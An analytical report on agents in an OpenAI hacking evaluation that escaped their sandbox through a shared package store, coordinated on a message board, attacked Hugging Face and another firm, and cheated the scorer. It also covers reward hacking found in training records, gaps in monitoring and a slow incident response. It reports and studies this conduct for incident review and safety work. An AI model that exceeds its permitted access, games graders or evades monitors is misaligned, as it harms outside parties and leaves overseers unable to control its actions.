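Deliberate concealment seems unlikely in most of this material, because the agents wrote down so much that counted against them. They described their plans to cheat in the same transcripts they expected a scorer to inspect. They seem to have assumed the scorer would look at their actions and ignore their thoughts. "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" one wondered. METR searched for agents that shaped their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. It isn't sure why, but notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. A model never rewarded or penalized for what it writes there has less reason to learn to disguise it.

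The agents' behavior also supports what they wrote about the scorer. They spent days looking for ways to deceive it even though they already had flags it would have accepted, and some ended their own runs to learn how it worked. This behavior is hard to explain unless they believed the second check existed.

The reasoning is less helpful for explaining why a particular agent joined the attack. METR found that agents often took up a line of work on the board without deliberating much. OpenAI had trained the internal research model for persistence and collaboration, so some agents might have joined whatever large project they found and then given the reason usually posted on the board. METR did not have access to the model, but researchers who do could test this by telling agents that the scorer checks only the flag and seeing whether they still attack outside systems.

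The published quotations are also a small selection. GPT-5.6 Sol found most of them, and METR suspects it was too charitable to the agents. The agents wrote clipped notes that the investigators sometimes couldn't interpret. A clear statement such as "not HF infra" is still good evidence that the agent understood the limit. Failing to find a thought is weaker evidence that no agent had it, because a search that finds little talk of deceiving humans could have missed a few agents that planned to.

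### "Rogue" or doing what it was asked

Newspapers called the agent "rogue" as soon as OpenAI disclosed its role. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, asked researchers the next day whether the word was right. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said it wasn't: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He thought the agent had simply cheated.

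Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair description if it meant behavior far beyond what OpenAI intended, not a model developing malicious goals of its own. He considered breaking into an outside firm a method the agent was clearly not allowed to use.

The agents' reasoning, which neither Woodward nor Hobbhahn had seen, supports Hobbhahn's version. Woodward was right that the agents' main aim came from the test: they were trying to get a passing score, and nothing in the published reasoning suggests that they meant to harm Hugging Face. But OpenAI had asked them to break into one assigned program through one specified flaw, and its instructions ruled out other methods. At least some of the agents wrote that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face and then attacked it anyway.

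"Rogue" can also suggest a rebellion, which is misleading for agents that spent days trying to satisfy an examiner that didn't exist. Woodward's description fits less well for the agents that knowingly risked their own chance of passing to get information for others. OpenAI had given each of them a task to solve alone, and no human had asked them to help the others.

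## Why the agents cheated: training records and later experiments

In its August summary, OpenAI named four patterns that contributed to the agents' behavior: cheating to earn a reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents taking on each other's goals.

The evidence for these patterns comes from the July test runs, OpenAI's records of earlier training, and an experiment with different instructions that OpenAI ran after the incident. Only the experiment tested whether changing the instructions changed the agents' behavior. The other findings are correlations, though some are very strong.

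Almost all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. METR's remit did not cover how the behavior arose in training, and METR notes that OpenAI removed some details about how it trained the internal research model.

### Tasks that no model had solved

The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, and the other 700 made up 7%. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents could have discussed at most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks.

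Wang and colleagues checked that the flaws could be triggered, but they did not have a working exploit for every task, so they couldn't rule out that some unsolved tasks were impossible rather than just very hard.

METR's figure of 30–40% impossible tasks seems to come from an email. In *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, the blogger abstatisticalconsulting describes asking the benchmark's designers, who estimated that 60–70% of the tasks were solvable in the standard setup. That leaves about 270 to 360 impossible tasks, well above OpenAI's figure of 198.

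Both numbers could be right. METR calls a task impossible if the specified flaw can't be used to exploit the target, even if another flaw can. But OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, so a model could have captured one through a different flaw in the same program, as GPT-5.5 did 90 times in the original experiments.

If the designers' estimate is right, at least 70 of the tasks OpenAI's models had "solved" had no legitimate solution. Yet agents rarely discussed solved tasks on the board. This suggests that most agents looked for help because they couldn't get a flag at all, and that worry about how they had obtained flags became important later.

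According to METR, agents found the board after getting stuck. Their targets were existing software packages, so they often thought of downloading a different version or looking for exploit instructions online. These ideas led them to Artifactory, where they noticed other agents' activity.

An impossible task made an agent much more likely to join the board, but most agents with unsolved tasks never did. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents and spread them evenly across the benchmark, about 4,400 would have had one of the 198 unsolved tasks, and only about 1,200 agents used the board.

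### Persistence and reasoning effort

OpenAI gave the agents different reasoning budgets, some far larger than its customers can get. It found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to join the board.

The agents may have had longer to find it. They may also have become more willing to break rules as they ran out of legitimate ideas. OpenAI reports that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

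The effects of time and difficulty are also hard to separate, because agents keep working until they solve their task, so they spend longer when they're stuck. If OpenAI assigned the budgets at random, comparing results across budgets would come close to an experiment, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it assigned them.

Giving up early can also hurt performance. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped after concluding that a flaw could not be exploited. It averaged 14 minutes per task and passed 7 tasks, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and passed 15. When the researchers gave another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, six hours instead of the normal two, it kept solving new tasks well past the two-hour mark.

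An agent that correctly concludes a flaw is unusable and stops gets the same zero on ExploitGym as one that fails, so the benchmark favors models that keep trying. This makes sense for measuring the limits of a model's ability, but it leaves an agent with an impossible task no good way to finish.

### How training rewarded cheating

Companies train models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. A grader that checks only the result gives an honest solution and a successful trick the same score. Earning a score through a trick is called reward hacking. In an example OpenAI published about ten years ago, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to keep hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

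OpenAI found newer cases when it reviewed the training of the models involved in the July attack. One agent had to recreate a software library, a collection of ready-made code, without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to the original and compare the results with its own. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment holding the original, and used this to get the library's code. It then copied that code into its submission and received a high reward.

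That agent had briefly considered whether this was acceptable: "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face dismissed their doubts similarly. OpenAI says the reward reinforced the copying. The reward may also have reinforced dismissing such doubts, but OpenAI hasn't tested that.

In the other case, an agent had to publish a post on a social media site inside its environment. The post's update time had to read exactly noon on 22 April 2025, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment and found that its browser had administrator rights. It used them to take full control of the system and change the time, and it too received a reward.

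This agent produced the result its instructions asked for and did not steal an answer. But the task was broken, and an agent that used only its intended tools would have failed. The spreadsheet task of 8 May had a similar problem, because the agent needed files from Google Drive and had no internet access.

OpenAI says it tries to fix broken tasks, but unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to find them all in large training runs. If a broken task remains, an agent that stops earns nothing, while one that gets around a barrier can earn the full reward, so training rewards the model for treating a missing tool as an obstacle to get around. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognizing broken tasks and stopping.

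Most of the cheating OpenAI found was simpler, such as looking up answers on public websites or in older versions of code. OpenAI points out that users sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what training should discourage.

Other companies' models also take unintended routes. The table shows how often each model in Wang and colleagues' main experiments captured a flag and how often it did so through the specified flaw.

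| Model | Flags captured | Through the specified flaw | In other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

Together, the models captured 206 of 575 flags (36%) in other ways. Wang and colleagues treat this partly as a sign of ability, since finding a second flaw takes skill. It is much less serious than attacking another company, but it shows that OpenAI's internal research model was not unusual in taking whatever route worked.

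### What OpenAI found in its training records

To see whether such behavior had become more common, OpenAI used AI monitors to examine the agents' reasoning, actions and final answers in the records of millions of past training and test runs. OpenAI had improved the monitors to detect the kinds of behavior it had seen in July.

Agents increasingly probed their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the internal research model. They searched for hidden files and grading code, inspected network and system settings, and tested the limits of their tools. OpenAI says rewards reinforced this behavior and may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July.

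The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI plotted the serious cases on an enlarged scale, which suggests they were still much less common than unauthorized communication as a whole.

OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, which lets an agent start a few helpers and divide a task among them. OpenAI believes that the models carried this habit over to tasks where the tool was turned off. Typically, an agent left a note on a shared system to help itself remember something or to test the system. Another agent found the note, realized that other agents were present and used the same place to communicate.

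In an invented example that OpenAI calls representative, an agent puts the answer to one test question into a web address and asks for the answer to another. If the exchange helps the agents earn a higher score, training strengthens the habit. OpenAI thinks this made agents more likely to use Artifactory as a message board.

OpenAI's researchers told METR that the models had tended to create such boards since at least May. METR adds that similar boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, so this behavior may not require OpenAI's particular training methods.

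Each published chart covers only one of the training runs used to produce the model, and the chart on probing covers only part of its run. OpenAI doesn't report how often the monitors were wrong. It also doesn't compare the model with a similar one trained without broken tasks or without the collaboration tool, which would help show how much these contributed to the agents' behavior.

Serious communication could also have increased because the original message board in Artifactory filled up, even if the internal research model's own tendencies stayed the same. Agents could use the board while the model trained, so later agents had more messages to find and answer. OpenAI could check this explanation by comparing runs with and without access to the board.

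### Why agents followed each other

Training to collaborate might also explain why agents accepted work from strangers. A researcher suggested this to METR, which did not investigate it.

Among agents that had used the main board, roughly 60% of those running on the internal research model joined the attack on Hugging Face, compared with about 30% of those running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These rough estimates assume that all of the attackers had used the board. METR found 1,074 board users running on the research model and 122 on GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the roughly 700 attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

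OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and collaboration, so this difference fits the training explanation. But the two groups may also have had different tasks, budgets or starting times. Neither METR nor OpenAI reports how many agents ran on each model in total, so we can't compare how likely agents on each model were to find the board.

Working in a large group may also have made agents less careful, because each could leave problems to the others. A few agents considered reporting the breach but decided it wasn't their job, which would fit this explanation. But neither METR nor OpenAI reports a comparison with agents working alone, so this is only a possibility.

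### The experiment with product instructions

After the incident, OpenAI created a test of how often models working on ExploitGym compromise systems outside their assigned task. One setup used the short, general system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before its task) that OpenAI gives research models. The other used the system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work) from one of OpenAI's products.

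With the product setup, the tendency to compromise outside systems could fall to less than 1% of its original level. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary.

The technical report is inconsistent about which product this was. The detailed description names Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose system prompt encourages models to stay within bounds and prevent harmful actions. An earlier passage and the shorter August summary name ChatGPT instead. OpenAI may have tested both or described one experiment in two ways.

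OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result doesn't show which change made the difference. OpenAI also doesn't say which models it tested. The internal research model may not have been among them, because OpenAI stopped running it on 25 July and told METR that its researchers no longer had access to it. A prompt that restrains one model might work less well on another with more training in persistence.

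The published description includes no mention of a message board or pressure from other agents. To test whether the model would still follow the product instructions after receiving messages like the "GO" that overcame one agent's doubts in July, OpenAI would need to include other agents urging it to ignore those instructions.

Even a 100-fold reduction might not have prevented the break-in. It would have left about seven attackers in July instead of 700, and a single agent found the exposed Hugging Face tokens and later carried out the first file-reading attack. The attack would probably have spread less with fewer agents to build on that agent's work, but a low rate of misbehavior can still cause serious harm when a company runs tens of thousands of agents.

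OpenAI doesn't report whether the product setup affected how many ExploitGym tasks the models solved. This matters because the July test was meant to measure their full hacking ability. If the setup's instructions only stop agents from leaving the test, OpenAI could use them in future evaluations with little effect on the results, but if they also make agents more cautious about the assigned target, the results could understate what the models can do.

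### How the explanations fit together

The experiment is the best evidence that the agents' setup mattered, but a lack of instructions can't fully explain the cheating, because the task instructions had already told agents to use only the specified flaw. Some agents also wrote that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face. The product setup may have worked mainly by making agents take such limits more seriously.

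Training could explain why the limits had so little effect in July. OpenAI found the same habits in its training records, including cases where they earned rewards, so a causal link is plausible. To test this link, OpenAI would have to retrain a comparable model without those rewards and see whether it still attacked outside systems.

Impossible tasks and persistence partly explain which agents looked for help, but not why so many then joined an attack on another company. Collaboration is important in explaining that, because agents could find the board, pick up a working method and join without having discovered anything themselves.

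OpenAI describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, long persistence, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The combination may have been rare, but OpenAI had reason to expect each part. Wang and colleagues had warned about impossible tasks in their paper, OpenAI had chosen to give some agents very large budgets, and agents had been leaving each other messages in Artifactory since May.

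## Why OpenAI took so long to notice

OpenAI's staff had seen some of those messages. One team noticed the message board in late May, and security staff came across it again on 27 June. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over Artifactory. OpenAI restarted its tests two days later, and agents were back on the internet within a day. The next alert that OpenAI reports came on 19 July.

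Most of what we know about this comes from OpenAI, whose handling of the incident was outside METR's remit.

### The warnings before the attack

Around 26 May, when agents first used Artifactory to reach outside addresses, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was or whom it told. Nobody closed the route, and agents kept using it in June.

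The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI knew in late May that models were exploiting a flaw to get online. This claim goes further than OpenAI's account. The team saw that the agents had internet access, but may not have known how they got it.

The team may also have missed what agents did once they were online. The agents were already using other people's Hugging Face accounts that month and probing the site for vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article. If OpenAI had traced this activity at the time, it could have warned Hugging Face more than six weeks before the July attack. OpenAI doesn't mention contacting Hugging Face about it before 20 July.

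On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep in the research environment. A port sweep tries many network connections to see which ones answer, and intruders often use it to choose their next target. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

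OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so a port sweep may have looked like part of the test. But each agent was supposed to work alone and attack only its assigned target, and the responders had found evidence that agents were working together and attacking other targets.

Responders seem to have missed a worse problem, the two administrator accounts that agents had created in Artifactory the evening before. OpenAI reports that responders found an unauthorized account only on 5 July. Agents didn't run their first plugin until 29 June, so stopping the run on 27 June would probably have kept them from executing their own commands inside Artifactory.

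A full investigation in June would have given OpenAI two weeks to find out what its agents had been doing. It might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI could have tested the same model again in July, and the agents used different flaws then.

The 4 July outage got a much stronger response. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt store online by 01:16 the next morning, under five and a half hours later. For an ordinary compromised server, this would have been a quick and fairly thorough repair.

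OpenAI says the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response. Yet on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. Responders had also kept a copy of the old store's contents, which should have included the messages.

Fortune (2026) reported after the Black Hat talk that OpenAI had discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July, but OpenAI's August summary calls the clearing of the board a "side effect" of the rebuild. If that is right, staff interrupted the agents' communication unintentionally, which helps explain why nobody checked whether it had resumed.

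OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July with the same research model, which still had reduced safeguards and access to Artifactory. OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but doesn't say whether it did so again after the rebuild. It also doesn't mention any extra monitoring for the new runs.

The agents' activity gave OpenAI plenty to monitor. OpenAI reports no alert from 9 July, when its network controls blocked an escaped agent's attempt to connect to the internet. By 20 July, the part of Artifactory that held the main message board contained about 20 million files and folders. METR and an OpenAI researcher found that, apart from messages and shared files, most of these seemed related to cheating on the tests. Heavy agent traffic had already caused one Artifactory outage, so a simple alarm on the number of new entries might have caught this activity.

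### The inquiry of 17 July

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by an AI agent system. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

That was reasonable to ask. But OpenAI knew that agents in a hacking test had taken over one of its servers less than two weeks earlier. One of its teams had also seen agents on the internet in May. The people who contacted Hugging Face may not have known about either incident.

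Hugging Face may also have missed a chance to connect the two cases sooner. By 20 July, its investigators had OpenAI's Artifactory address in their records. Neither company has said when the investigators found it. If they had it on 17 July, a more detailed conversation could have connected the cases three days earlier.

### From the alert to the shutdown

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests about identities and permissions, sent from accounts that belonged to Artifactory. The second group of agents made these requests while breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and nothing about the requests pointed to Hugging Face.

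Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. OpenAI says it did this "shortly after investigating the initial alert", but doesn't say when anyone started investigating. The alert came on a Sunday, just after five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends. OpenAI doesn't say whether staffing slowed any of its responses.

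The agents read the 956 stored credentials two hours and 40 minutes after the alert and broke out onto the host machine more than an hour after that. If responders had stopped the runs within two hours of the alert, they would probably have prevented both.

The agents had made themselves administrators with a signing key that the earlier group had stolen, and this led investigators back to the July attack. The investigators found that the theft had involved a file stored on Organization 1's service. They used the file to identify the account, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the material saved there.

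Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after it was breached, and this overlap linked the two investigations. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six agent-created pods and closed the routes to administrator access. Later that day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It required every job in the research service to run inside a small virtual machine, and at first it cut off all outgoing connections. OpenAI also blocked the service's access to Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from the service. The compromised cluster, its database and its storage needed a full rebuild.

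Shutting down the model took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the internal research model's family had stopped, and OpenAI had locked away the weights, the files that contain a trained model. OpenAI says all training and use of the model itself ended on 25 July. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down another version from the same family, which it had found still running with little traffic.

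### How long the delay was

The length of the delay depends on which events mark its start and end. The figures below use the times in OpenAI's list of key events, except for the time of the agents' last command at Hugging Face, which comes from Hugging Face's records.

| From | To | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach an outside address through Artifactory, 26 May | Alert of 19 July | Almost 54 days |
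| Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt store, 8 July | Alert of 19 July | About 11.5 days |
| Agents first run a command at Hugging Face, 11 July | Alert of 19 July | Almost 8 days |
| Agents run their last command at Hugging Face, 13 July | Alert of 19 July | Almost 6 days |
| Alert of 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the runs | About 5.5 hours |

The best measure of how long the July escape went undetected is 11.5 days. Staff saw some of the agents' activity during the 54-day period and did not stop it, so the 54-day figure does not measure how long the activity went unnoticed.

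A month before OpenAI published these times, Reuters reported that "at least a week" had passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's realization that it was responsible. iTnews ran the story under a headline that begins *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* and adds that OpenAI "did not notice for a week". Another outlet ran it as *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026).

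Reuters counted from around 9 July, when an agent tried to break out of the test environment, according to its sources, to Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July. It stopped there because the sources said only that OpenAI made the connection after the disclosure. OpenAI dates its discovery to 20 July, which would make the count about 11 days. The "days" in the other headline fits the time between the end of the attack on 13 July and OpenAI's discovery.

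OpenAI's spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked what they were. Reuters did wrongly describe hundreds of agents as a single agent. But its timeline has proved mostly accurate, and if anything its sources underestimated the delay. The sources also said the two companies first communicated on or around 20 July. This is compatible with OpenAI's customer inquiry on the 17th if the sources meant the first contact about OpenAI's own role.

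One of Reuters' sources said monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests of the models. Reuters could not establish a link to the July attack, and OpenAI does not describe any such case in its August report.

### Why the warnings had so little effect

Staff mostly treated the warnings as ordinary security faults. They traced a port sweep to a known test and repaired a flaw in a server. Repairing the flaw usually ends the problem, but agents that are looking for any way out will try another route. In July they found one within two days of the repair.

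OpenAI acknowledges that its agents' actions do not "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories." But agents were already known to break out of test environments. In May, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from major AI companies had acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping a sandbox. OpenAI had contributed to that report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

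The alerts also gave staff little idea of what the agents were trying to do. A tool that watches networks and accounts can detect a port sweep, but it can't distinguish an agent exploring its assigned target from one planning an escape. The agents' recorded reasoning often showed which they were doing. OpenAI used AI monitors to read such reasoning in many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the July tests.

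It is unclear whether the monitors covered the training runs in which the message board began. If they did, either the monitors or the people receiving their reports missed weeks of unauthorized communication. OpenAI writes in the technical report that its monitoring had focused on coding "rather than research workloads", which makes it more likely that the monitors did not cover those runs.

The team that saw the board in May and the on-call staff who identified it in June each understood part of the problem, but what they knew did not reach the leaders of the July response. The volume of data may have contributed. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.

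Senior managers did receive a more general warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no new protections followed. The Times saw the messages. The quoted passage doesn't specify what monitoring the employees wanted, so we can't tell whether it would have caught the July escape.

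OpenAI agents later attacked a wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about that attack for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. This dispute is about what OpenAI disclosed, and it is not evidence that executives knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary published the same day, it writes more bluntly that they "should have", but leaves out the alert of 27 June.

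That alert best supports the view in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). The tool worked and staff traced the alert to the agents' test, but the test continued. OpenAI reports no alert from 8 to 19 July that anyone could have acted on, so the problem in that period was different.

### Whether OpenAI's current monitors would have caught the attack

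OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have detected the early activity and paged the security team "more than a day" before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans, and METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. A monitor would have needed to catch only a few of these agents to raise an alarm.

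A page more than a day before the first leak from Hugging Face's servers, at 04:38 on 11 July, could have been early enough to protect the company. It would have come about five hours or more before an agent shared the 14 Hugging Face tokens. It might still have been too late for the Modal customer, whose application the agents had taken over on 9 July.

However, OpenAI adjusted its monitors while investigating the incident to catch more of the behavior it had found, and it doesn't say whether the monitor in this test included those changes. If the monitor did include them, the result shows that it can recognize an attack OpenAI had already studied, but is much weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

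OpenAI also doesn't report how often the monitor raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged even 1% of 20,000 agents, staff would have 200 false alarms to check. A better test would use incidents that OpenAI had not used to improve the monitor, and would count false alarms as well as successes.

A page also has to lead someone to stop the run. Responders received the 27 June alert two weeks before the breach, far earlier than the page OpenAI describes, but let the test continue. A page containing an agent's plan to attack another company would have been harder to dismiss than an alert about a port sweep. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, and its claim about the monitor depends on their doing so.

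OpenAI makes a similar claim about auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen and can block them or ask the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments on records from the incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested.

OpenAI doesn't say how many records it tested or how it chose them. The reviewer checks only actions that need extra permissions, so it may not have seen the agents' early steps, such as creating folders in Artifactory, which at first required no login. Replaying old records can't show what an agent would have done after being blocked. These agents spent days looking for ways around obstacles, so some would probably have tried again with an action that the reviewer didn't flag.

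The reviewer would also have to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones, since the test required agents to break into their assigned targets. OpenAI doesn't report how many legitimate steps the reviewer flagged. OpenAI also says its product filters would have marked the ExploitGym work as unsafe, but they would have stopped the agents that followed the rules too.

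## How the public account widened from July to August

The public learned about the incident in pieces over nearly six weeks. Some facts came out late because investigators hadn't found them yet. OpenAI already knew others when it published its first account on 21 July, including that its agents had a message board and had taken over one of the company's own clusters.

| Statement | What was new | What it corrected | Could OpenAI have said it earlier? |
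|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July: Hugging Face's disclosure | An AI agent system had broken in | First account | No. It made the connection on 20 July |
| 21 July: OpenAI's first post | The attackers were OpenAI's models, taking a hacking test | The attacker was no longer unknown | No. It published a day after making the connection |
| By 26 July: Reuters on the delay | OpenAI had taken at least a week to notice | The impression that OpenAI had caught the attack itself | Yes. It knew when its own alert had come |
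| 27 July: Hugging Face's timeline | A day-by-day record, and a launchpad on another company's infrastructure | Only one of the two dataset flaws had let agents run commands | Only in part. Most of it came from Hugging Face's logs |
| 28 July: Reuters on Modal | The launchpad belonged to a Modal customer | The attack had reached beyond Hugging Face | Unclear. OpenAI hasn't said when it learned of Modal |
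| 28 July: OpenAI's update | Agents got out through Artifactory and used four outside accounts | The "pre-release model" was a research prototype | In part. It had found the storage account by 20 July |
| 5 August: OpenAI's Black Hat talk | The message board, the early July outage and the takeover of OpenAI's cluster | The trouble had begun in May, not July | Mostly yes. Staff had dealt with all three by 20 July |
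| 26 August: OpenAI's report | Staff had seen warnings in late May and on 27 June | Agents were online before any known break-out from a container | Yes, in principle. Some staff knew at the time |
| 26 August: METR's report | About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 attacked | The main motive was to learn about the scorer | Probably not in July. OpenAI was still gathering transcripts in August |

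### The first two statements

On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, but it got much of the attack right. It described "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" and thought the attacker's software looked like a security research harness, which was close to the truth. It was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data.

OpenAI's post five days later named the benchmark and GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned a more capable unreleased model, and described the kind of flaw that had let the models out. The company called its findings preliminary and promised more when the investigation was complete. It gave no date for the attack or for when it discovered the attack, and it didn't say how many agents were involved. The post switches between "the models" and "the model", so a reader could easily think only one or two systems were involved.

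The post's headline reads that OpenAI and Hugging Face "partner to address security incident". The post also includes a chart of AI models' growing hacking ability and an invitation for security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

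Others mainly wanted more information. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Forlini that the company should share "far more details" (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know whether a "top-level agent" had been aware of what its subagents were doing. The August reports described separate test runs with no agent in charge of them all. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted 13 points to explore, and within days OpenAI brought him in as an investigator.

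In the 21 July post, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Four days later he was calling for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He had met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details of the hack for others to study. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build defenses.

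### What reporters and Hugging Face added

When Forlini's article came out on 24 July, neither company had given the exact dates of the attack. Reuters soon got them from Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and reported that OpenAI had noticed nothing until well after the attack ended.

The same story gave an early hint of the message board. *Reuters*, a summary by Paganini (2026) for the website Security Affairs, quotes the story's sources as saying that an agent had left notes "apparently for future versions of itself" on how to escape OpenAI's constraints. The August reports showed that agents mostly wrote to others running at the same time. But the agents of 19 July did use a key and code that an earlier group had left behind, so the sources weren't entirely wrong about future versions.

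Neither Hugging Face's 23-page timeline, which OpenAI had helped with, nor OpenAI's seven-bullet update of 28 July named Modal, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. Reuters named Modal that day, after Modal's technology chief and two other sources confirmed it. When Seetharaman, Satter and Cai asked OpenAI about the Modal customer for that story, the company declined to comment specifically and referred them to its update.

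OpenAI had a good reason not to name Artifactory at first. Other companies used the same software, and naming it before JFrog was ready could have helped attackers find the flaws. JFrog published its security notices on 27 July, and OpenAI named the product the next day.

### The Black Hat talk and the August reports

OpenAI revealed the most damaging facts about its own systems at Black Hat on 5 August, in what Willison calls a "last-minute presentation". The public account had previously begun in July, with an escape from a working sandbox. OpenAI now traced the events back to May, when agents were leaving each other notes, and disclosed that an outage had alerted it to the compromised package store before the attack on Hugging Face.

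Axios reported in its headline that the agents had breached OpenAI's systems before breaching Hugging Face. That is true of Artifactory, where agents became administrators on 26 June. But they took over OpenAI's Kubernetes cluster on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

The talk still left out what staff had known before July. When the technical report came out on 26 August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* led with the news that one team had seen the message board in May and that on-call staff had let a suspicious test continue in June.

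The report leaves out the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company didn't respond when asked about it. She also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's, with no code and none of the agents' messages that were shown at Black Hat. OpenAI did quote more than a dozen messages and pieces of reasoning in the shorter summary it published that day.

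### Edits to the published accounts

OpenAI added updates dated 28 and 29 July to its 21 July post. In an undated line at the top, it also promises a technical report "in the coming weeks". The line closely matches a statement a spokesperson gave Forlini on 24 July, so OpenAI probably added it around then.

The post's original text seems to be unchanged. A sentence Forlini quoted from it on 29 July, about the models, still reads the same, and the post still says that the agents were trying to get test solutions. Only archived copies could rule out a small unmarked edit.

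OpenAI left the old text of its post in place, which is good practice because readers can see what it first said. But it didn't add the Black Hat findings or note that its view of the motive had changed, so someone who relied on the post alone would not have learned about the message board. Hugging Face instead corrected the text of its timeline on 29 July to say that Modal had not been hacked. Forlini reports that it did so "quietly".

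### Whether OpenAI published as it learned

OpenAI deserves credit for acting quickly in July. One day after it linked its models to the breach and informed Hugging Face, it told the public that they were responsible. It promised a fuller account from the start and delivered a 37-page report 36 days later.

That report also contains facts that outsiders would have struggled to discover, such as the decision on 27 June not to stop the test, and that OpenAI could have left out to protect its image. OpenAI also let METR publish a finding that contradicted the company's first explanation of the motive.

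Some later corrections depended on work that nobody had done in July. The first selection of transcripts missed most of the agents behind the attack, so OpenAI could not have given a reliable count of them on 21 July.

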